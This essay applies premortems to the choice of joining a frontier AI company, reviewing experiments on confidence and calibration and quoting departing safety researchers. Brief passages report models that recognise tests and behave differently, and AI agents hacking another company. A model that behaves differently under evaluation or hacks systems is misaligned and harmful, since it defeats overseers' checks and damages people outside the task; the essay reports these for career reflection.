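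Confidence fell most in the premortem group, with a reported effect of 0.81 standard deviations, which psychologists usually regard as large. Only this group differed from the control group, so it matters that the imagined outcome is bad. Students in the premortem group also tended to lower their ratings of how well they understood the plan, although this fell just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, it could be as useful as the fall in confidence, because a candidate who realises how little they know about a job can ask the company more questions.

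The size of the effect is uncertain. Each group had only about 18 students, and an experiment that small tends to reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. The students also gave their second rating before they proposed any solutions, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the fall in their ratings would have lasted.

### Premortems done alone

Most people deciding about a job will do a premortem alone. In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues compared individual premortems with group ones. They expected groups to lose more confidence, but found no statistically significant difference. Their poster reports an F statistic of 0.85 and a p-value of .772, which don't match. The F statistic was probably meant to be 0.085, which would give that p-value, but the difference wouldn't be significant with either F value.

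This result doesn't show that premortems work as well for people working alone as for groups. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, and in a small study the data may be unsurprising even when the difference is large. If the 43 students were split about evenly, the true difference had to be nearly 0.9 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is larger than the effect of the premortem in the researchers' first experiment. If groups did better by half a standard deviation, an experiment of this size would miss it almost two times out of three.

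To show that the two ways of working are about equally good, researchers would have to decide which differences are too small to matter, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger. Even an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would require about 350 participants.

The task also gave groups little chance to do better. Every student read the same email about passwords, so nobody had inside knowledge to share, unlike the team in Klein's air-campaign story. A candidate can gain such knowledge by consulting a former employee of the company. In the experiment with the unfamiliar plan, groups did produce more solutions than individuals.

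The evidence is better on the separate question of whether a solo premortem affects confidence at all. It comes from a much larger set of studies in which people recruited online worked alone.

### Blame without action

Gandhi, working with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, ran three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. The researchers preregistered the three main studies, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data.

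- In the first study, 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs.
- In the second, 708 people made predictions for fantasy football, a game in which players score points from the performance of real athletes.
- In the third, 615 people set themselves a health goal.
- In the pilot, 85 people predicted how many of 20 anagrams they would solve.

The researchers paid people according to their results in every study except the one about health. Each study compared a premortem group with two others. People in the premortem group imagined that they had done badly and gave at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, the other groups imagined that they had done well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Everyone then had a chance to improve their result, for example by doing research or changing a prediction. To measure confidence, the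 studies had people rate how well they would do, rank themselves against others or estimate their score.

The premortem lowered confidence, especially in comparison with imagining success. Keysor and colleagues found a difference from a control group only for the premortem, which suggests that at least some of the gap comes from the premortem lowering confidence rather than from imagining success raising it. Gandhi's participants worked alone, so the social mechanism can't account for the whole effect. In the three main studies, people reported their confidence after they'd had the chance to act, and the effect persisted. But not all of them had written down solutions, as Veinott's students had before their confidence recovered.

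The premortem also had the unwelcome effect of making people more likely to blame luck, the weather or other outside causes, and less likely to mention their own skill or effort. The researchers found this by coding each reason by whether it was within the person's control. Psychologists call this self-serving attribution, the tendency to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure.

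Outside causes sometimes do explain a failure. Someone who bets on a basketball game has no influence over the players, and an injury may decide the result. The bias toward outside causes is harder to excuse when the person controls much of the outcome, as with a health goal. A job at a frontier AI company mixes the two. A candidate may write that the chief executive abandoned a safety promise, which could easily happen and which they couldn't prevent. They may leave out that they saw the promise weakening for a year and said nothing because they wanted a promotion. The story is then pessimistic about the company but flattering to the candidate, who has to look deliberately for their own part in the failure.

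Stingl and Geraldi (2023), in *Imagining futures*, found something similar with a different method. They watched how 42 master's students in Denmark searched for information while identifying risks or opportunities in a project, then interviewed them. Those looking for risks tended to use simpler strategies and engage with the project more passively, while those looking for opportunities thought more about how they could overcome barriers. This suggests that thinking about bad outcomes can make people feel more like spectators, though the study didn't test premortems and the students had no training in risk management.

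Gandhi found that the groups didn't differ in whether people acted to improve their results. If this holds generally, it is a serious problem for the method, because the purpose of a premortem is to change the plan. The cadets and engineers did produce better plans, but they were working in teams on a shared task, and the engineers had instructions to recommend changes. Gandhi's participants could move on without changing anything. A person working alone can't assume that a list of worrying reasons will lead them to act, so they need to make revising the plan a required part of the exercise.

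### Lower confidence and better calibration

Most of the trials measured how sure people were but not how often they were right. People are well calibrated if about 70% of the predictions they give a 70% probability come true, and likewise for other probabilities. A premortem improves calibration only if it brings people's stated probabilities closer to how often their predictions come true.

The same fall in confidence can improve one person's Brier score and worsen another's. The Brier score for a single prediction is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A candidate who is 90% sure that they will still be doing mostly safety work after a year scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if they are right and 0.9², or 0.81, if they are wrong.

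Suppose predictions like this one come true 70% of the time. The candidate's expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, which is 0.25. If a premortem reduces their confidence to 75%, their expected score improves to 0.2125. But if such predictions come true 90% of the time, the candidate's original confidence was accurate, and the same premortem makes their expected score worse.

| How often such predictions come true | Expected score at 90% confidence | Expected score at 75% confidence |
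|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.1125 |

In general, if the true rate is p and the stated probability is f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term reflects how unpredictable the event is, so nobody can reduce it. The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. Moving from 90% to 75% therefore helps only if the true rate is below 82.5%, the midpoint. A candidate can also overshoot. If the true rate is 70% and a frightening failure history moves them from 90% to 45%, their expected score is 0.2725, worse than the 0.25 they would have had without the exercise.

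Many people would probably benefit from being less confident. In a study by Friedman, summarised by ScienceBlog, participants judged statements about international security. When they expressed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time, and about 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less confident in every answer. If candidates judge jobs at AI companies in the same way, a method that lowers their confidence in every judgment will help most of them.

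Some candidates, however, start out too doubtful of themselves, as people often do when they compare themselves with others on a hard task. A premortem may give a capable researcher in this position more reasons for self-doubt and lead them to decline an offer they should have taken. The average changes in confidence reported in the trials don't show how many people's confidence moved in the wrong direction.

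### How measurement can mislead

An experiment can also make a technique appear to reduce overconfidence when it doesn't. In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons studied a method in which people assign a probability to every possible range of outcomes instead of giving a single guess. For a football score, someone might assign 10% to 7 to 12 points, 30% to 13 to 18 points, and so on until the probabilities total 100%.

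Earlier researchers had asked some people for a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. They asked others to fill in a probability for each possible outcome, and calculated a 90% range from those. The calculated ranges were wider and contained the right answer more often, so filling in probabilities appeared to make people less overconfident. But Hu and Simmons noticed that people faced with a row of boxes may feel they should put something in each one, even for outcomes they think are impossible. This would widen their calculated ranges even if their beliefs hadn't changed.

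To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants first made a prediction, such as how many points a team would score. Only some of them filled in the probabilities. Everyone then rated how confident they were and how likely their prediction was to be nearly right. In one study, they also chose between a guaranteed 20-cent bonus and a bet on their prediction that could win them 40 cents. Across ten preregistered studies, filling in the probabilities usually made people more confident and sometimes made no difference. Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite. They suggest that assigning probabilities reinforces what people already believe.

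A candidate who believes that a job will go well may become more certain after spending an evening dividing 100% among the possible outcomes. This is a risk for careful candidates, who might see such a table of probabilities as a safeguard against overconfidence.

Veinott and Keysor compared groups on the same measure of confidence, so their results don't have the fault that Hu and Simmons found in the earlier research. But students who have just spent several minutes explaining why a plan failed can guess what the experimenter expects, and may report less confidence than they feel. Hu and Simmons mention this danger for techniques that openly tell people to consider other possibilities, as a premortem does. A bet would be a stricter test, because people who only wanted to please the experimenter would lose money by betting against their real beliefs.

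### What nobody has tested

No trial, including those from 2022 to 2026, appears to have tested a premortem on a career or moral decision. The experiments concern a lockdown, a torpedo, passwords, field challenges, an engineering task, sport, health and anagrams. A later study, *Help! My team failed*, examines how a premortem affects groups and their results, which is also different from one person's choice of employer.

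The difference matters because a job decision involves pressures that most of these tasks lack. A candidate may have strong motives to accept or decline, while a student has little reason to want a stranger's lockdown plan to succeed. A premortem might help the candidate more, because there is more overconfidence to remove, or less, because a motivated person can write a failure history about minor problems and avoid the one that would make them decline.

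The tasks in the experiments also had an agreed meaning of failure, such as losing a basketball game. But a researcher at a frontier AI company might succeed at everything they planned, win promotion and help to release a dangerous model a year earlier. If candidates were told only that "the job went badly", many would imagine being bored or dismissed. None of the trials shows whether people think of moral failures without a prompt.

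Researchers could test some of this by recruiting people who have offers from AI companies, randomly assigning them to write either a premortem or a list of pros and cons, and asking them all for probabilities of specific events within a year, such as leaving the company or changing teams. A year later, they could calculate each person's Brier score. They would need several hundred participants, and that many people with suitable offers would be hard to find. They would also need different questions for people who declined their offers. The scores would measure how well people had predicted their own working lives, but not whether their work had made AI safer.

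## Writing a premortem for one's own job decision

A project team that runs a premortem mostly imagines trouble for itself, such as a late product or a lost contract. Someone who takes a frontier AI job may benefit from it while other people, who have no part in the premortem, are harmed. An employee who dislikes the work can leave and recover, but quitting may not help those people, because the company keeps whatever the employee built. 80,000 Hours' *How to make tough career decisions* suggests that people choosing a job for a couple of years can favour the option with the best upside, because they can switch if it disappoints. This advice applies only when the options have similar downsides, which may not be true of a frontier AI job. So before writing the premortem, a candidate needs to decide what would count as failure, and for whom.

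### Three meanings of failure

A job can fail as a career move because the work is dull, the manager is poor or the employer's name becomes a liability. It can also fail because the person's work did more harm than good, compared with what would have happened if they had turned the job down. Or an AI system may cause a catastrophe that the person's work contributed to.

Any of these can happen without the others. An employee who raises the chance of a disaster from 5% to 6% has done harm even if no disaster follows and their career thrives. Another employee might improve the safeguards of a model that is later involved in a disaster, but the disaster might have come sooner or been worse without their work.

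The definition of failure changes what the writer looks for. If the announcement is "a year has passed and I regret taking this job", most people will probably think of boredom, exhaustion or a reorganisation. If it is "a year has passed and my work did more harm than good", they have to find something they did that made a difference, often something they did well. Skill makes a career failure less likely, but it increases the harm if the project is a bad one. The announcement "an AI system has caused a disaster, and my work was one of the causes" leads people to look for single moments, such as signing a report or keeping a warning to themselves.

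One weakness of the catastrophe version is that a writer can describe the disaster at length without mentioning their own part in it. A simple rule to prevent this is that every failure history must name a piece of the writer's own work and describe what it led to.

80,000 Hours includes a premortem in its guide, in which the reader imagines that two years have passed and that they have failed and regret the decision. The reader decides what counts as failure. Elsewhere, the guide separates harm to others from harm to oneself, telling readers to modify or eliminate any option that many people think is likely to do harm in an important field, and any option that seriously threatens their own long-term happiness or prospects. Applied literally, the rule about harm to others would exclude many jobs at frontier AI companies, including some that 80,000 Hours' own review recommends. A candidate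 who still wants to consider those jobs needs a more precise test than this rule, and can get one by writing one premortem about harming others and another about harming themselves.

An imaginary crystal ball is useful here because it can show net harm, which nobody could measure in real life. The writer assumes the harm happened, explains how, and can then ask which parts of the story they could have seen at the time.

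### The date, the alternative and the moment

80,000 Hours describes a next career step as a commitment of one to four years. One year and three years are reasonable points at which to imagine that the decision has failed, because different failures show up at each. Within a year, a manager can leave, a project can change, and a promised role can turn out to be something else. Slower changes in a person's opinions, spending and friendships may only show after three. In *How to Decide*, Duke, a former professional poker player, tells readers to choose a reasonable period for the decision to play out and imagine the day after it ends. Without a fixed day, almost any story would fit, because the writer wouldn't have to say what has happened by then.

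A catastrophe might come more than three years later, or after the person has left. The history can still end on the chosen date if it describes what the person had contributed by then.

A job is a good or bad choice only in comparison with the alternatives. 80,000 Hours' *Making your plan and putting it into action* calls narrow framing, the habit of considering too few possibilities, the most dangerous bias in decision-making. It cites a study of 317 strategic decisions. When managers considered more than one alternative, their organisations adopted their choices more often and found them less disappointing. An adopted choice can still be wrong, and managers differ from job-seekers. But "should I take this offer?" is a yes-or-no question about a single option, which is the kind of question the guide warns about.

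The premortem should compare the offer with the best alternative job the person could realistically get, named and described in as much detail as the offer. If they have no other offer, the alternative is to stay in their current job and search for a few more months. Chughtai, who was about to join a safety team at a frontier AI company, deliberately left comparisons with particular alternatives out of the post *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* (2025) and asked readers to supply their own.

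A reader who replied to the post made this comparison the centre of the argument. If a safety-minded candidate declines, the commenter argued, someone who cares less about safety takes the job. The candidate then looks for funding to do safety work elsewhere, and because money is scarce, either they or another researcher goes without. The argument involves four quantities. Let J be the good that someone does in the company's job and A the good that someone does in the alternative job. Ignoring what the displaced people do next, the gain from joining is

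(J with you − J with the next candidate) − (A with you − A with the next candidate).

Suppose a candidate would do 6 units of good at the company or 5 at a nonprofit, and the next candidate would do 4 at the company or 1 at the nonprofit. Joining gives a total of 6 + 1 = 7 and declining gives 4 + 5 = 9, so joining does 2 fewer units of good overall, even though the candidate would personally do more at the company. The commenter assumes that the next candidate would be much worse at the company and nearly as good elsewhere, which would make joining better. Another reply to the same post refers to an "abundance of funding", so even the facts behind the assumption were in dispute. Nobody can estimate the four numbers with any confidence, but they are a useful check on a failure history, which is incomplete if it leaves out who would otherwise have had the job.

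The best time to write a premortem is after the offer arrives and before the candidate accepts it. Before the offer, they know too little about the role to write anything specific. Intent HQ's *How to make better decisions*, a worksheet that follows Duke's method, allows a premortem either before a decision or immediately after it. The timing matters little when a decision is easy to reverse, but a premortem done after accepting a job can improve the plan and will rarely change the answer, because the candidate may already have turned down the alternative, given notice and moved house.

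A candidate should also leave several days between the exercise and the deadline, because a premortem produces questions that take time to answer. 80,000 Hours recommends starting with the steps that take the least effort, such as an hour or two of reading and one conversation, then talking to three more people in the field. It often meets people who consider drastic steps such as quitting before trying anything this easy.

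Employees have no offer deadline, so they can choose their own date for a premortem, such as the month before an annual review, and compare staying with the best job they could move to. Whittlestone (2015), writing on biases in career choice, warns that people continue on a path because of the years they have already put into it, and that knowing about this error doesn't seem to help much. Whittlestone suggests that they imagine their experience and qualifications had just appeared from nowhere. An employee who does this can ask, much as a candidate would, whether they would apply for their own job today.

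### Bad outcomes after good decisions

Suppose a candidate asks the right questions, estimates an 85% chance that the safety team will survive the year, and joins. The company then closes the team. If the estimate was accurate, this happens to about one in seven candidates who reason this way, and they decided just as well as the other six. Duke compares such choices to poker, in which a player can lose with the best hand, and calls the habit of judging a decision by its outcome "resulting". In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Duke gave the example of people who take a job, dislike it and conclude that they were stupid to take it.

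Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles and their outcomes. The students rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and found the same bias.

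Because a premortem begins with a bad outcome, it can lead a candidate to judge the decision by that outcome alone. After writing a convincing account of a bad year in the job, the candidate may feel that taking it would be foolish, even though any good option could turn out badly.

Duke's "Knowledge Tracker", a tool for judging past decisions, records what a person knew at the time separately from what they learned afterwards. To adapt it for a premortem, the candidate first writes a dated page of what they know about the job. After finishing a failure history, they mark each cause in it as already known, possible to find out now, or impossible to know yet. A serious cause they already know about counts against the job immediately. They should investigate any cause they can find out about. A cause they can't know about yet is a matter of luck, and only its likelihood should affect the decision.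 For example, a candidate can't know that a particular manager will leave in March, but they can ask how long managers on that team usually stay.

The same page also protects against mistaking good luck for a good decision. A person who joined without asking any questions and happened to get an excellent manager made a poor decision, and Duke notes that people are much less willing to examine poor decisions that turned out well.

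A candidate can reasonably accept a 15% chance of wasting a year of their own life, but a 15% chance of hurting people who had no say in the decision is harder to justify, even when the expected benefits are the same. Chughtai makes the related point that someone may reasonably feel bad about working for an organisation that builds such a risky technology, even in a role that promotes safety.

### How a frontier AI job can fail

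Chughtai collected arguments for and against joining before accepting the offer, and those against can serve as a list of possible failures. They are one person's considered opinions, informed by conversations, and the post's information about particular companies dates from January 2025. A candidate should write their own failure histories first, then use the list to see what they left out. Otherwise they may copy a general complaint from the list without working out how the problem would arise in the job they have been offered.

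Someone in a safety role can still speed up the development of powerful AI. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* points out that developers can train a model to score higher on tests for dangerous capabilities. A comment on Chughtai's post argues that an ordinary capabilities researcher probably hastens powerful AI more than an equally skilled safety researcher does. But safety researchers are often trying to understand how the systems work, so their ideas may matter more if progress depends on new ideas. The commenter considered this the best argument against working on interpretability but was not persuaded to oppose it.

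A company can also use safety work for publicity, which critics call safetywashing. The work improves the company's reputation but does nothing for safety, or helps capabilities more than safety. Chughtai thinks this is hard for the researcher to notice and harder to do anything about. Readers disagreed about how much it matters. One considered it among the strongest reasons against joining and thought Chughtai's post gave it too little space. Another replied that companies can win public goodwill far more cheaply than by studying extinction, which most people find a strange subject. A third answered that the few people it impresses include influential ones and potential recruits. A failure history is more useful if the writer names the particular decision that the good publicity made easier.

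Chughtai expects employees' views to drift towards the middle of the views they read and hear each day. The typical employee of a frontier AI company may be less afraid of future systems than the newcomer is, and the newcomer also has a financial stake in the company's success. The drift can be too slow for the person to notice. Chughtai allows that the company's view may be closer to the truth, which makes this failure difficult to write about, because "I stopped worrying" could describe either learning or corruption. The writer of the history has to explain what changed the person's mind, and whether it was evidence or only familiarity.

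In the simpler case of a changed role, the company moves someone from the work they joined to do to work they would have refused at the interview. This rarely happens all at once. Duke's "Dr. Evil game" is an exercise for such cases. Readers imagine a villain who controls their mind and makes them fail, but only through decisions that are each easy to justify. For example, a safety researcher could reasonably help another team for a month, then stay to finish what they started there, and after four such decisions they may be working on a product.

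An employee may stay silent because of a contract or out of ordinary caution. Companies differ widely in what they let staff say in public about safety or about how soon powerful AI may arrive. Chughtai gives the example of an employee who approves of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of frontier AI, but finds it hard to support the group openly. Even without a rule against it, knowing what colleagues would think can be enough to keep the employee quiet. In a failure history, the writer should say what they knew, who needed to hear it and what they stood to lose by speaking up.

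People may stay too long because they come to own their shares in stages, known as vesting, and lose the rest if they leave. There is nearly always another stage ahead. The years already spent also make it harder to leave, as Whittlestone describes, and so does the hope that conditions will improve.

In the last failure on the list, the person does decent work at the company but would have done something better elsewhere. This failure is the easiest to miss because nothing visibly goes wrong. Chughtai argues that most people will struggle to pursue risky, exploratory research of their own at these companies, and that most of the promising lines of safety research began elsewhere. For example, the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. However, if powerful AI is only a few years away, a new idea from outside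 the companies may arrive too late to be used. One employee who replied to the post also said they had been given a "shocking amount of research freedom", though they thought their experience was unrepresentative.

### Finding one's own part

Several of these failures are easy to blame on the company, the market or the times. In Gandhi's experiments, people who did a premortem leaned towards outside causes, so a candidate who writes whatever comes to mind will probably describe a failure caused by events rather than by their own choices.

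Duke's version of the premortem is a partial remedy. In Intent HQ's worksheet, each person gives three to five reasons for the failure that were within their control and three to five that were not, with a rough probability for each. Some of the reasons must therefore concern the writer. But the writer can still list "competition between companies" as outside their control and think no more about it, while filling the other list with harmless faults such as poor time management.

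A stricter remedy is to question every outside cause. For each one, the writer answers three questions:

- What did I do that helped this along?
- What did I know at the time?
- What could I have refused?

One cause a writer might list is "someone else would have built it". The writer may answer that they built it themselves, about six months earlier than the next hire would have, that they knew the team was short of people with their skills, and that they could have refused the project or the promotion that came with it. The original cause may still be true, but it omitted the six-month difference.

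"The race forced the company to release early" works the same way. A junior engineer cannot control a race between companies, but may have skipped a test, agreed to a shorter deadline or called a rushed check thorough.

This is an untested adaptation of Duke's method. A conscientious person may take the blame for events they had no real influence over, so "nothing" has to be an acceptable answer to any of the questions. Others may treat the questions as a form to fill in and give small, comfortable answers. A friend who reads the answers can often spot either problem.

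### A second premortem, on declining

A candidate who does a premortem only on joining examines the faults of only one option. This is a problem because explaining an event makes it seem more likely, even when people know it is hypothetical. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reviews a long series of experiments that found this effect. In the earliest, people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have joined the Peace Corps or died by suicide. They then rated whichever event they had explained as more probable. The effect also appears when people explain their own future success or failure, and in one study it lasted for at least a week.

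This suggests that premortems may lower people's confidence simply because they have just explained a failure, whether or not they have discovered anything about the plan. A candidate who writes three vivid accounts of disaster at an AI company and none for other jobs could talk themselves out of a good job.

In Hirt and Markman's three experiments, participants who explained two different outcomes made less biased judgements than those who explained only one. The second outcome had to be plausible, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first. Explaining two outcomes seems to show people that the future is less predictable than they thought, so they consider other outcomes on their own. This is a reason to write more than one failure history for joining, and to make the history for declining as believable as the rest.

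Imagining an option can also make people more likely to choose it. In six studies reported in *Imagine Before You Decide* (Enz and Tamir, 2025), people tended to choose the option they had pictured, whether the decision was about snacks, online videos or their own lives, though the effect was small for personal decisions. Enz and Tamir warn that picturing an option negatively could still lead people to choose it, and they don't know what happens when people picture several. A premortem on joining alone might therefore push a candidate either way. The obvious precaution is to run one on declining too, though no experiment has shown that this removes the bias.

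The premortem on declining uses the same dates and the same three meanings of failure. The person may have lost a good career, done less good than they would have inside the company, or watched a disaster that their work there might have helped to prevent. Someone who declined has already refused, so the third question about one's own part becomes what they could have accepted, asked for or offered.

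The story of declining the job shouldn't assume the candidate would have had too much influence, either. Chughtai thinks changing a whole company's view of safety is "probably far harder than you think", so a story in which the candidate would have turned the company around is no more plausible than one in which a junior engineer ends the world. Writing both premortems also doesn't settle whether causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. Many people believe it is, and they can give more weight to the story of joining.

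80,000 Hours also suggests a "pre-party", in which the reader imagines that an option went far better than expected and explains why. This is useful, particularly for pessimists. It can't replace the premortem on declining the job, since someone who imagines success at the company learns little about what might go wrong elsewhere.

### One applicant's premortem

Hanneke, an invented applicant, is a 31-year-old software engineer who has spent four years testing AI systems for a bank. A frontier AI company has offered her a job on the team that checks, before each release, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Her best alternative is a nonprofit that runs similar tests from outside. It pays less than half as much and has funding for 18 months. Both want an answer in ten days.

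She begins by writing down what she knows and dating the page. The recruiter said that testing would take up about four-fifths of her time, but the contract lets the company move her to other work. She has met her future manager twice and liked him. The company must approve anything she publishes. Nobody has told her whether the people who train the models can use the tests.

Her first attempt starts from the announcement that "a year has passed and the job went badly". In ten minutes she lists a lonely move to a new city, a manager who resigned and a testing tool that nobody used. These are all career failures, and none involves anyone outside the company, so she starts again with a stricter announcement.

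In the first history, a year has passed and her work has done more harm than good. In the spring she built a set of 400 hacking tasks that could score a model in an hour instead of the week the old method took. In her second month the training team asked for a copy, because a fast score would show them which version of the model was best at finding faults in software. She was new and they were friendly, so she said yes. By autumn they were training models on tasks very like hers, and both the company's coding product and its models' ability to break into networks had improved. The company cited her tests in its launch announcement as proof of its caution. Then her manager left, and the new one lent her to the coding team for three months, but she was still there at the end of the year.

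The second history ends after three years. A criminal gang has used one of the company's models to shut down hospital computer systems in several countries, and patients have died. An inquiry finds that the company tested the model for four days when its own plan called for three weeks. Hanneke signed the test report. In her first year she would have objected, but since then she had seen six shortened tests, none followed by anything bad. The colleagues she most respected thought the full-length test was excessive. A large block of her shares was due to vest in two months. She put her doubts in an appendix and told nobody outside the company.

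When she lists the causes, most of them concern other people. She applies the three questions to each.

| Cause as she first wrote it | What she did | What she knew | What she could have refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else would have built the tests | Built them months sooner and shared them | The training team wanted a score to improve | To hand over the tasks without a written rule on their use |
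| The new manager moved me | Agreed, and never asked for a return date | Her contract allowed the move | A second three months |
| The race cut the testing time | Signed the report after four days | Which tests nobody had run | To sign a report that called the testing complete |
| The gang attacked hospitals | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

She then compares the causes with her dated page. She already knew that the company could move her. She can't know what criminals will attack or when her manager will leave. But she can still ask the company whether the training team has access to the tests, who may shorten a test, and whether anyone has ever refused to sign a report. She also has a reason to look for a former member of the team, who may answer these questions more freely than the recruiter.

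In the third history, she declined the company's offer. Three years later, she has done less good at the nonprofit than she would have done at the company. The company gave the nonprofit access to each new model only a few days before release, so the nonprofit's reports came out after the launch and changed little. The funding ended after 18 months, and she went back to the bank. Another engineer, about as able as she was, took the job at the company and agreed when the training team asked for the tests in the second month.

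Hanneke's first explanation is that the funders lost interest. She is less comfortable admitting her own part, which is that she knew about the 18 months when she accepted and never asked how early the nonprofit would get to see new models. She could have asked the company to put a rule about the tests in her offer, or to let her start later. She also notices that she had looked forward to telling her friends she had turned the company down.

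In both imagined histories, whether she joins or declines, the training team gets the tests. Joining does some good here only if she would have refused where the other engineer agreed, and in her own account of that second month she did not refuse. She has a little evidence about how she would act, because she twice held up a launch at the bank after a system failed a test, but both times her manager had already agreed with her.

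## What people who joined, stayed or left report

Hanneke's failure histories are limited by what she can imagine. A candidate can check histories like these against accounts by people who have held these jobs, several of whom resigned in 2026 and published their reasons. The accounts help show what went wrong in practice and how much of it a newcomer could have foreseen.

### Two departures from Anthropic

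Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British pretraining researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. According to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months.

Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reproduces the thread in which Coxon explained why he quit. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first despite the risk. Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic understood the danger better, but he was still doing the same kind of work in the same race.

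Coxon told Axios that he reached his breaking point as models became harder to monitor and the pressure to win grew (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He said that models that recognise when someone is testing them had once been science fiction but were now a daily fact of the work. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Coxon also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he predicted that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. A reader can accept his account of what he saw and still disagree with that prediction.

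Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before their shares vest, and Coxon left two months short of that. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he criticised that company against his own financial interest. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though he may still have misjudged the risk. He has since decided to leave the industry. He urged researchers who remain to call for different conditions, and hopes American companies will agree to slow down together. Neither company immediately replied to AFP.

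Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. As an example of the danger, he cited a recent incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe, but Benton thought this was partly luck.

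Benton chose to keep working on safety from outside the AI companies, at the evaluator METR. He doubts governments will be willing to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what they are building. At METR he hopes to show that independent checks are possible, which would give the companies more reason to deal with the risks. Hanneke's nonprofit job is similar, and in her third history it failed because the evaluators saw each model too late to change anything.

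Benton doesn't say in his post what he expected when he joined Anthropic, or what his work there achieved. Neither he nor Coxon says that taking the job was a mistake. Someone can be right to join and right to leave later, so a resignation alone is not evidence that they regret joining.

### David Robinson and OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and gave his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had helped draft the company's preparedness framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

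Robinson objected mainly to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

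The safety staffer who quit OpenAI didn't blame his former colleagues. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him describing them as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. If he is right, careful people can still produce careless results when their company hurries from one launch to the next. Candidates who trust a company mainly because they liked their interviewers may overlook this risk.

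OpenAI told Reuters that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Constantin reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved a launch of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. The shelved launch supports OpenAI's reply in one case, but it doesn't show how often launches go ahead over the objections of safety staff.

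### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

Complaints like Robinson's were already public in 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team that May, the same month the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Leike as saying that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to the newsletter Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, the team got only about 1% or 2% of the company's computing power, instead of the promised 20%.

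Leike then joined Anthropic, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history of OpenAI. Coxon made the same move about two years later. A person who blames one company's management has good reason to try another, but changing companies doesn't help if the cause is competition between companies.

Other people who left complained of limits on what they could publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. He expected to have more impact at a nonprofit, with more freedom to publish,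 and said OpenAI had offered to support the work.

Years earlier, Brundage had been concerned when OpenAI, whose nonprofit status had helped attract him, set up a for-profit arm. He later accepted the change, partly because so many colleagues had raised the same concern. He may have been right to be reassured, but a newcomer could easily assume that someone will act on a worry just because colleagues share it.

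Someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 and said nothing may have been content, or may have signed an agreement never to criticise the company.

### People who share the worry and stay

Two senior researchers at Anthropic publicly supported much of what Coxon said but kept their jobs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports what they wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers' methods can only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour.

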